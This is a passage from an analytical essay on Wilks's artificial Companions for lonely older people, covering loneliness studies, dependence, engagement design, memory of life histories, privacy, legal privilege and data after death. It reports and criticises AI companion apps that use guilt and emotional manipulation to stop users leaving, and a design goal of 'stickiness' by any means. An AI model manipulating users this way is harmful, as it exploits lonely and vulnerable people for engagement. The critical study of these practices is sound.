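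Loneliness is a better basis for the comparison than survival. *Granny and the robots* describes a 2008 study by Banks and colleagues, who found that residents of long-term care homes became less lonely when AIBO, a robot dog, visited them, and that visits from a real dog helped no more. This supports Wilks, but the control group received no visits, and the Sharkeys suspected that the residents' ordinary days were so dull that almost anything would have helped. They wanted the robot compared with a person who sat with residents, held their hands and chatted.

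They also asked whether the benefit would last. Residents of one Japanese care home liked a conversational robot called ifbot for about a month, but it then sat in a corner for most of two years. The home's director said that stuffed animals were more popular. Wilks and Jasiewicz dismissed this in their 2014 paper as a matter of poor performance, not ethics. They were right that a dull robot is no argument against a good one. But ifbot's failure does matter to a case for companions that rests on how much they help people, although current chatbots converse far better than ifbot did.

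### What "nothing" means

The Sharkeys had asked who would leave their granny in the exclusive care of robots. Wilks and Jasiewicz replied that nobody was proposing exclusive care, and that the real question was whether a companion carer was better than nothing. They pointed to the very large numbers of old people alone at home with only the television for company. They cited the Japanese word *kodokushi*, for old people who die alone and are found long afterwards, and asked who would refuse their parents a robot given that prospect.

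The third step of Wilks's argument is sound, and some of the best figures supporting it come from his opponents. Sharkey and Sharkey (2012), in *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care*, cite a 2008 report by the charity Help the Aged, which found that 17% of older people in the UK had contact with family, friends and neighbours less than once a week, and 11% less than once a month. A Companion that detected that its user had stopped answering and called a doctor could at least prevent the long delay before the body is found in cases of *kodokushi*, and might sometimes prevent the death.

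The claim that a companion is "better than nothing" is also hard to deny for someone who has no other company. Jecker, a bioethicist, goes further than Wilks and argues that failing to offer robot friends to socially isolated older people harms them and threatens their dignity. But a companion may change how much human company its user gets. Suppose a carer visits a woman for half an hour every day. Her son buys her a companion, and the council decides that she is now less isolated and cuts the visits to two a week. She is better off than she would be with no company at all, but before the companion arrived she saw a carer every day.

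Sparrow and Sparrow argued in *In the Hands of Machines* (2006) that, because of economic pressure on elder care, almost any use of robots would reduce human contact. Sharkey and Sharkey observed that visiting carers are the only daily company many old people have, and that care robots are meant to reduce the number of carers needed. Families might also reduce their contact, and *Granny and the robots* imagines them easing their guilt with the thought "Don't worry about Granny, she's got the robot to talk to".

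Wilks and Jasiewicz found the claim that safe robot care could worsen isolation "hard to follow", given the risk of *kodokushi* (dying alone and undiscovered). But robot care could worsen isolation if it replaced visits that a person has now. Their argument holds for people who have no visitors, but it is much weaker for those whose visitors are looking for a reason to come less often, and companions will be sold to both groups. Wilks compared having a companion only with having none. Knox and colleagues set a stricter test, which also counts a companion as harmful if people end up worse off than they would have been with a more responsibly designed one.

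He also replied that human carers can be dreadful. Wilks and Jasiewicz referred to a "flood of cases" in the UK of care workers jailed for abusing the elderly, and suggested that a robot might be safer. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks human contact is always preferable. It is a weaker defence of Wilks's own Companion, which talks but does not lift, wash or feed anyone, so an old person mistreated by a carer would still need a carer.

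### Whether anyone has a right to company

The Sharkeys held that everyone has a natural right to contact with other humans. Wilks and Jasiewicz denied this, saying there was "no such right anywhere" and no corresponding duty to provide company.

The two sides may have been talking about different rights. A right to mix freely with other people forbids anyone to prevent it but doesn't oblige anyone to provide company. Robot care that kept an old woman shut in her flat would violate this right, and Wilks gave no reason to reject that right. His remark about duties concerns a right to be provided with company, which is far more contentious. The law largely supports him on this. Sharkey and Sharkey conceded in 2012 that there are "no specific rights to companionship". They had to look for support in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights' articles on cruel treatment and on taking part in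 cultural life, and they were unsure whether someone living alone with robots was being subjected to anything. They proposed instead to treat human contact as part of the right to welfare and medical treatment, because the evidence linked it to lower stress and a lower risk of dementia.

Nobody can owe an old man friendship on demand, but a health service could owe him a weekly visit, just as it owes him treatment. Taking away company he already has could also be wrong, even if he never had a right to it. By 2018 Wilks thought that a responsible society would have to support a talking prosthesis for old people, partly because they needed someone to talk to. If society owes them a machine to meet that need, it is odd for him to deny that it could owe them a visitor.

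### Cheering up a miserable user

A companion for lonely people will often find them sad, and Wilks wanted it to ask whether they would like cheering up. The Uppsala paper describes how it might act on the answer, following a plan by his colleagues Worgan and Moore. The Companion would map the user's emotional state as a point in a two-dimensional space, with the happiest states towards the top right, and then either draw the user towards that corner or stay with them in their current mood.

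Asking users what they want is the right default for an ordinary bad day. It is less safe for someone who is depressed and says every evening that they would rather be left miserable, because a Companion that agrees every time will keep them company without giving them the help they need to get better. Knox and colleagues distinguish what a person wants now from what they want to want. For example, a smoker may crave a cigarette but also wish to quit. A Companion could respect both kinds of want by asking the user on a good day what to do on bad ones and when to suggest ringing a friend.

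CALONIS could hardly consult Patient X in this way. Its emotion model, taken from the Companions project, was designed to return the user to a set point in the emotional space. Wilks and Jasiewicz called this part of the system highly experimental.

### "Stickiness" and Victorian reserve

The aim of "stickiness" by any means, in the same paper, fits badly with the rest of Wilks's thinking. There was a decent reason for it, since X would not use a program that failed to hold his attention, and everything else, including cognitive tests, depended on his using it. His wife also had to find the program acceptable. But Wilks and Jasiewicz defined his well-being during conversations about old pictures "by his willingness to continue interacting", so a program that X could not stop using would count as a complete success.

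A lady's companion who used any means to hold her employer's attention would not have known her place. The "dependence" on Wilks's Victorian list refers to the companion's reliance on her employer, but needing to keep her post gave her every reason to make herself indispensable. A company that lives on subscriptions has the same incentive. In *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, Figueroa (2026) describes an industry that has built its business models around cultivating attachment, which he calls "affection as a service".

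*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which responded with emotional manipulation when users said goodbye. They appealed to the user's guilt, hinted at what the user would miss, or used words that mimicked physically holding the user back. These tactics significantly increased engagement.

### Loneliness and dependence among chatbot users

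Randomised trials can avoid the self-selection that distorts comparisons between pet owners and other people, because they assign companions by chance. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for three weeks. The trial had 183 participants, and a follow-up four weeks after it ended found that the word games were more habit-forming than the companion, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. That counts against the idea that companion chatbots are inherently addictive. But three weeks is very short compared with the lifetime that Wilks had in mind, and people who are told to use a chatbot may respond differently from people who seek one out. A habit is also different from an attachment, whose loss people may mourn.

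People can be less lonely and more dependent at the same time. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) reports that Liu and colleagues sorted chatbot users into several types, including "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than others but scored higher on problematic use. A researcher who measured only loneliness would have counted these people as successes, and perhaps Wilks would have too.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through reduced interaction with other people. The Sharkeys feared a similar loss of human contact, but here the user may be the one who withdraws. The link alone does not show what causes what, because people whose social lives are already shrinking may turn to AI companions more.

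Users also depend on whoever runs the service. *Irresponsible Counselors* cites a study by Laestadius and colleagues in which some Replika users reported intense feelings of loss when the company abruptly changed or ended the relationship. Figueroa writes that a group of women in China suffered psychological distress in 2023 when a popular "boyfriend app" closed. Wilks wanted a Companion to last its user's whole life, but few software companies could promise that.

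Young users should be considered separately. Common Sense Media estimated in 2025 that 52% of American teenagers used AI companions at least a few times a month, a figure Knox and colleagues cite. In a study of students who used chatbots built on GPT-3, an early large language model, 90% were lonely, far more than in comparable student populations, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. Lonely students may have been more likely to seek out the chatbots. Neither figure is much evidence about older people. Teenagers who talk to a chatbot instead of classmates may miss practice at making friends, but a widow of 85 had that practice long ago, and her friends may have died.

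### Older users, ElliQ and rules on dependence

The best trial with older people tested Paro, the robotic seal. Robinson and colleagues randomly assigned 40 residents of a retirement home to sessions with Paro or to bus trips, bingo or crafts. Loneliness fell significantly in the Paro group compared with the other group, even though the alternative activities were fairly sociable. In *The Paro seal robot* (2014), Sharkey and Wood give this trial more weight than several other favourable studies, which they warn were run by the robot's inventor or his colleagues. But an activities organiser ran the Paro sessions in the trial, and residents talked more to one another when the robot was there. Sharkey and Wood thought it unclear what good the seal would do someone left alone with it, which is how Wilks pictured the old person on the sofa.

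ElliQ is much closer to that picture. It is a talking device for older people who live alone, shaped like a desk lamp with a touch screen beside it. New York State piloted it in 2022 and Washington State from 2024, and Washington's Medicaid programme began paying for it in 2026. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) studies the code of ethics of its maker, Intuition Robotics. Two of the seven authors work for the company, one as its chief executive, and both contributed to the documents studied.

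The code is almost the opposite of trying to keep users engaged by any means. Under the heading "Human Connection First", it commits the company to making a device that encourages contact with other people and limits how often it approaches the user each day. The code gives no number for this limit, which covers only the device's approaches, so a lonely user could still talk to it all day. The paper describes the company's intentions and reports no results on loneliness or dependence. Berlinger and colleagues acknowledge that long-term data on older adults' use of AI tools do not yet exist, so Washington began paying for ElliQ before anyone could know its effects over many years.

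A company can change its own code at any time, and Knox and colleagues conclude that existing law struggles to address the harms companions may cause. New York requires reminders every three hours that the companion is not human, as does California for minors. These may break up a long session, but they don't address how much users should rely on the companion. Figueroa proposes a ban on undisclosed advertising in companion conversations, which would remove one reason for companies to keep people talking. Companies could still sell subscriptions, and could still help sell them with messages that make users feel guilty for leaving. A rule against those messages would be easier to enforce than a general ban on fostering dependence, because an inspector could say goodbye to a companion and check its reply.

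## Who controls the life history a companion stores

A user who manages to part with a companion leaves behind everything they have told it. Wilks hoped this would be a record of the user's whole life, and the Senior Companion was an early attempt to collect such a record.

### From photographs to a family tree

The Senior Companion started with a photograph. Software found the faces in it so that the program could ask about the person on the left or the right. The program asked who the person was, how old they were at the time, where they were and what the occasion was. It had no fixed list of answers to collect, and the user could change the subject at any time.

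*Demonstration of a prototype for a Conversational Companion for reminiscing about images* (Wilks, Catizone and colleagues, 2010) describes how the program stored users' answers. If a user called John said "Mary is my sister", the program turned his speech into text, then found "Mary" in a list of about 40,000 first names and "sister" in a list of almost 800 family relationships. Using a rule for sentences of this form, it took "my" to refer to the speaker, whose name it already had. It then discarded the grammar and stored what remained as three linked items: Mary, sister of, John.

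About 50 further rules produced facts that nobody had stated. For example, if Mary is John's sister, Tom is Mary's son and John is male, then John is Tom's uncle. *The Companions paradigm as a method of eliciting and organising life data*, an undated paper from about 2008 by Wilks, Catizone and Mival, gives the example of a user called Kate who has mentioned her mother Sue and her daughter Sarah. The program can work out that Sue is Sarah's grandmother and refer to this later.

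The store was kept between sessions. In a sample conversation illustrating the team's goal, a user explains that his friend Bill, pictured at the TT motorcycle races, was at college with him. A week later he shows a picture of himself in the pub with Bill and Bill's wife, and the program asks whether this is the Bill from college.

Wilks and colleagues also wanted the program to label pictures that the user had not discussed. Once the user had said that a photograph showed Sarah's birthday, the program could give the same label to others taken at about the same time or place, without asking. After the user had identified Sarah three or four times, it could use face recognition to look for her in the rest of the collection. The record would then contain guesses as well as what the user had said, and the team suggested giving each label a probability. The researchers knew that such collections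 are sensitive, and avoided the problem by using pictures from their own lives.

### Autobiography for everyone

In his 2018 lecture Wilks described the purpose of storing a life history in a Companion as "democratising the art of autobiography". Many old people spend much of the day sorting photographs, which he saw as an attempt to make sense of their lives. The same wish leads more literate people to write memoirs, even when they have little to report. *Death and the internet* (Prospect, 2010) is almost certainly also by Wilks, since its author says he ran the Companions project for its first two years. It adds that autobiography has so far been limited to people with talent, resources and leisure. A Companion would let anyone leave their children something similar.

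Much of the work of assembling a life story would be putting events in order. A man may be sure that his brother's children were born after his own wedding and before his wife died, but not know which child was born first. The prototype did not get that far, and in 2010 Wilks and colleagues described a coherent narrative as the overall aim, "not yet achieved". A current language model could write one from the same material in a minute or two, so the difficulty now is producing one that the user would recognise as theirs.

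Wilks saw this difficulty and repeated a colleague's remark that James Boswell was an inaccurate Companion to Samuel Johnson, but that this no longer matters because the Johnson we have is largely Boswell's. O’Hara (2010), in *Arius in Cyberspace*, a chapter of the book Wilks edited, points out that Johnson supplied much of the material and had considerable editorial control, yet would not have endorsed the result. He didn't even like being called "Dr Johnson". Readers know that Boswell wrote the *Life*, but a story that a Companion composes from its user's photographs would pass for the user's own account. The user's grandchildren could not tell which parts came from their grandfather and which the Companion had generated from a rule about birthdays.

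Wilks and colleagues ended the early paper by questioning an assumption behind their whole method, that a Companion would store all the memories it could and forget nothing. They called it "possibly a wrong one", since people seem to need to forget a great deal, but did not say what a Companion should forget. *Artificial Companions and their Philosophical Challenges*, which calls companions "memory stewards", treats what to record and how to edit it as open problems. In *Advocating an ethical memory model for artificial companions from a human-centred perspective*, Vargas, Fernaeus and colleagues tested a proposed design for a companion's memory against three major ethical theories.

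A Companion could forget a fact by erasing it, or by keeping it but no longer mentioning it. If it stopped mentioning a quarrel that a woman and her sister made up years ago, she would be spared the reminder, but someone who later got hold of the record could still read about the quarrel unless the Companion had erased it.

### The user and the company

In 2006 Wilks argued that most people could not control or "own" the information about themselves without help. The Companion he proposed as a remedy puts much of that information in one place. In the Uppsala paper of 2010 he accepted that commercial, security, governmental and research interests might all want what a Companion had learned, or even the contents of every Companion in a society. He argued that if the law gave people ownership of their data, with rights over its sale and distribution, it would automatically cover whatever a Companion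 had drawn out of them, but he added that most countries had no such law.

The announcement of a lecture that same month, Wilks (2010), *What Will A Companionable Internet Agent Be Like?*, raises the question of whether a government or the manufacturer will demand access to the information Companions hold. In 2018 Wilks asked again what safeguards there should be against the state or a company, but the printed lecture does not give an answer.

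Ownership would settle less than he hoped, because a life history includes facts about other people. The record of the man with the photographs includes where Bill studied, whom he married and where he drinks. The user can't own his life history outright if Bill owns the facts about himself, but if the user owns them, Bill loses control of them even though he has never spoken to the machine.

European law gives living people rights over their personal data without using the word "own". Under the General Data Protection Regulation, they can get a copy of their data, have it erased in many circumstances, and take it to another provider. The right to take data elsewhere covers only what the person "provided", and the regulators' guidance excludes what a company has inferred from it. John could therefore take his statement that Mary is his sister, but not the inference that he is Tom's uncle.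 That exclusion would matter little to him, but he might mind more if the company had inferred from the timing and spelling of his messages that he was drinking again.

Ordinary assistants now have the kind of memory that Wilks found missing from Siri and Alexa. In April 2025 OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory so that it could draw on all of a user's past conversations. Users can switch this off, delete particular memories or hold a temporary chat that creates no memories. OpenAI says that deleting a conversation does not delete a memory saved from it, so someone who wants to remove a confession has to delete both the conversation and the saved memory.

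Even that may not be enough. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York, hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times, ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted. These included many that users, who had no part in the dispute, had asked it to delete. The obligation to keep new logs ended that September. Wilks's ownership rule would not have protected the users either, since a court can order an owner to preserve evidence.

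Chiu and Foote (2026), in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?*, interviewed fifteen users of services such as Replika and Character.AI. They distinguished privacy between user and chatbot from privacy between user and platform, and found that users mixed the habits of personal conversation with an awareness of the institution behind it. The lady's companion herself kept the secrets she heard, but a company holds what an artificial companion is told, and the program's manner is no evidence of how the company treats that record. Register, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, call the combination of a human face and large-scale data processing "a wolf in sheep's clothing".

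### Police, priests and doctors

Wilks raised the question of police use mainly to set it aside. He wrote that a Companion would obviously be useful to detectives investigating a murder suspect, and that talking to one might then raise the issue of self-incrimination. He added that some people might want a Companion to have a status like that of a priest, a doctor or a spouse, who "cannot always be forced to give evidence" in common-law countries, but he did not say whether he wanted this himself. He then turned to family secrets, which he introduced with the words "more realistically".

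The prospect of police using a companion's records has turned out to be quite realistic. In October 2025 federal prosecutors in California cited a suspect's ChatGPT exchanges in a criminal complaint about the fire that destroyed much of Pacific Palisades. The right against self-incrimination is little help in such a case, because it protects people from being compelled to testify, and they talk to chatbots voluntarily. If a company holds the record, investigators can get it from the company with a warrant, without questioning the suspect.

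Privilege would be a stronger protection, but American courts have not created one for conversations with companions. In February 2026 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that a fraud defendant's exchanges with the chatbot Claude about his own case were not privileged. He found that Claude was not a lawyer and that its maker's privacy policy gave the defendant no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. In July 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the order to preserve its logs, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that conversations with AI should be protected like conversations with a therapist.

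The most promising comparison is with a therapist. The US Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapists in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), largely because patients would not speak frankly without it. A widower who censors himself will also get less from his Companion. But a therapist has duties to the patient and can lose a licence for breaking them, whereas a software company owes its users mostly what its terms and general data law require. It would be odd to give conversations with a Companion the same protection as therapy while leaving the company free to use them for advertising. The case for privilege would be much stronger if the company had to accept duties of confidence in exchange.

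O'Hara's chapter suggests a different argument, based on his view that people do part of their remembering and reasoning with things outside their heads. Stealing a laptop with years of someone's work on it is therefore more like an attack on the person than stealing a DVD player of the same value. A companion goes further than a laptop because it can act for its "original", his word for the person whose knowledge it holds. O'Hara concludes that a companion is neither a mere tool nor the same person as its original. He compares the puzzle to the early Christian dispute over the Trinity, with a body, an avatar and a furry handbag in place of Father, Son and Holy Spirit.

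On this view, if a man can no longer remember without his Companion, reading it is rather like reading his mind. That is a serious reason to limit access in his case, but a weaker one for a healthy user who has talked to a Companion a lot, because diaries also hold memories and investigators can often read them.

### Telling Tommy

Discretion was on Wilks's list of Victorian virtues, and the philosopher Margaret Boden thought it the one a machine would lack. Her three-page contribution to his book, *Conversationalists and confidants* (2010), has a one-line abstract: "Conversationalists, maybe – but confidants?" Wilks quoted her argument at length in the Uppsala paper. Boden argued that most secrets are kept only from certain people. A user could tell a companion to keep something from Tommy, but we normally expect a confidant to know without being told what Tommy should not hear, whether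 to spare Tommy or the person who confided. Boden asked how a machine could do this, doubted that users would always remember to give the instruction, and wondered how a companion would cope with a family feud.

Wilks replied that he saw no difficulty in programming a Companion to keep explicit secrets, including from a named person, and that it would be less likely than a human to forget the instruction. He suspected that people have less instinctive discretion than Boden believed and usually have to be told what not to repeat. He also thought much of the problem would not arise, since a Companion would normally deal with one person and could keep its phone calls to others short.

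An invented example shows a limit of this proposal. Jean has cancer and tells her Companion never to let her son Tommy know. Tommy rings to ask whether his mother is free for lunch on Thursday, and the Companion replies that she has a hospital appointment at one. The Companion has not disclosed the stored fact, so it has obeyed the instruction as Wilks proposed to code it, but Tommy now has a good idea of what is wrong.

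To keep the secret, the Companion would have to consider what Tommy could infer from each true thing it might say. The Senior Companion already drew inferences from stored facts, so it could in principle have checked its replies the same way, but its rules were about family relationships. A current language model can usually infer that a hospital appointment suggests illness, but it still has to choose what to say instead. "I can't discuss Thursday" would alarm Tommy almost as much, and "she's at the hairdresser" is a lie. A good lady's companion would have said, "She's busy on Thursday, would Friday do?"

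Register and colleagues describe the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which helps to show where the disagreement lies. The theory asks whether information flows in a way that suits its context. That depends on whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind it is and what convention governs sharing it. For example, Jean's Companion may tell a taxi driver about the hospital but may not tell her son. Wilks's explicit secret specifies a fact and a forbidden recipient, while Boden was talking about the conventions, which people mostly follow without stating them.

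Wilks was right that people often need to be told what to keep private, and some relatives let things slip anyway. A Companion could also ask the user, as Wilks recommended for sad users. Asking "Tommy may ring about Thursday. What shall I tell him?" would have solved Jean's problem. But a Companion that asked about everything would soon become tiresome, so it would still need some sense of which facts were delicate, an ability Boden thought it lacked.

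His point that a Companion deals with only one person is harder to accept, because he repeatedly described Companions talking to each other. In the abstract of *On being a Victorian Companion*, he expected this communication to be important and helpful to users, and saw nothing in principle to stop Companions from handling secrets sensitively. A column on the project in The Oxford Times suggests that they might work together to order their owners little presents, or gossip like Victorian servants below stairs. Immediately after assuring Boden that secrets were easy to code, Wilks said that Companions would in time "gossip among themselves behind their owners’ backs".

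The two claims are consistent if the gossip covers only what nobody has marked as secret. But nobody has marked Boden's unspoken secrets, so the gossip could include them. Boden had also pointed out that telling another person's Companion something may amount to telling that person. If Jean's Companion mentions the hospital to Tommy's while they are choosing her a birthday present, Tommy's Companion may well tell him out of loyalty.

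### The patient who said he was not married

The same problem arose in a real case when Patient X, the veteran in the CALONIS trial, said while his wife could hear him that he was not married. Wilks and Jasiewicz saw that the problem would grow once X and his wife each talked to CALONIS separately, because somebody would have to decide what CALONIS should not tell one of them about its conversations with the other. They planned such separate conversations, partly to test these limits.

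The same paper also calls many of the arguments about privacy "somewhat moot" for a patient like X. It argues that privacy requires having information one would wish to keep from others, and that someone with little or no short-term memory may have no access to such information. X's ability to function might depend on his carers knowing everything about him, which would make privacy meaningless.

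This can't be right as it stands, because people can be wronged by exposure they do not remember. A surgeon who shows friends photographs of an unconscious patient wrongs the patient, even if the patient never finds out. Register and colleagues note that limits on access may matter in themselves as well as for preventing embarrassment or worse. X's poor memory makes later embarrassment less likely, but it does not make his remarks other people's business, and he may have minded when he spoke even if he would not mind an hour later.

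The argument from care is better, but it supports only limited disclosure. X's wife needed to know about his medicines and where he went when he left the building, but she did not need a transcript in which he denied being married to her. X's answers could be random, so the denial may not have expressed a belief, and reporting it could have hurt her needlessly. A sensible rule for CALONIS would have been to tell her what she needed to know for his safety and treatment and keep the rest private. Wilks and Jasiewicz were already looking for a rule of this sort, so it is strange that they called the issue meaningless.

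### After the owner's death

Wilks gives the example of a user who might say of some part of the life history, "this must never be told to my children, even when I am gone". He thought a Companion could decide what to divulge to which children, relations, friends and colleagues, and that Companions would almost certainly require new laws on their ownership, inheritance and destruction.

Some laws now cover what happens to personal data after death, though they were written for email and social media. The General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to the dead and leaves the matter to each member state. French law lets people leave directions about keeping, erasing or passing on their data after death, and a company's terms cannot take that right away. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that the parents of a dead girl had inherited her Facebook account, including her private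 messages. Most American states have adopted a model law that gives priority to instructions left through the provider's own online tool, then to the will, then to the provider's terms of service. If a father left no instructions, what he told his companion could therefore go to his children in Germany, while in much of the United States the outcome might depend on the provider's terms.

Wilks also speculated that a Companion might, with its owner's advance permission, be "a source of conversational comfort for relatives after the owner’s death". He called this wildly speculative in 2010 and repeated it in 2018. In his Prospect essay, he imagined the Companion answering questions in the dead person's own voice, which it would have learned over years of conversation. He thought this might be no more than an updated form of the farewell videos some people leave for their funerals.

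The main difference between a Companion and a video is that a Companion would make up new sentences and speak them in the person's voice, whereas a video contains only what the person chose to say. O'Hara's chapter has a better comparison in Plato, who wrote dialogue for Socrates for decades after his execution. The character began as a fairly lifelike portrait and became a mouthpiece for Plato's own philosophy. If a daughter asks the Companion whether her father forgave her, it will give an answer that he may never have given anyone.

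Companies and individuals have since built chatbots from the messages and recordings of dead people, sometimes without their prior consent. Wilks's condition of advance permission is sensible and stricter than that practice, but it does not address the company's interest in keeping the bereaved talking to the chatbot. Ings, reviewing the digital ethicist Carl Öhman in The Spectator, quotes Öhman's warning that if industry alone manages our digital past, the question of what to do with the data of the dead becomes "What parts of the past can we make money on?"

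O'Hara would let the Companion do more than comfort people. Great-grandchildren could ask it about someone they never met, and it might help interpret a disputed will or tell a doctor whether a patient who appeared to be brain-dead would want life support switched off. He required the model of the person to be accurate and certified, but admitted that accuracy is hard to define for personality and opinions. For a will or life support, the family should at least be able to see whether the Companion is repeating what the person said or inferring it from other preferences, since someone who once called hospitals dreadful places has not thereby refused treatment.

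O'Hara expected that a companion might protect its original's privacy more carefully than the original did. He recalled Plato's complaint that a piece of writing "doesn’t know to whom it should speak and to whom it should not", and thought new technology could supply this knowledge. This puts him on Wilks's side against Boden. The dead are the hardest case for both O'Hara and Wilks. While Jean is alive, a Companion that is unsure what to tell Tommy can ask her. After her death, Tommy may ask it how long she had known she was ill, and she may never have said whether to keep that secret after she died.
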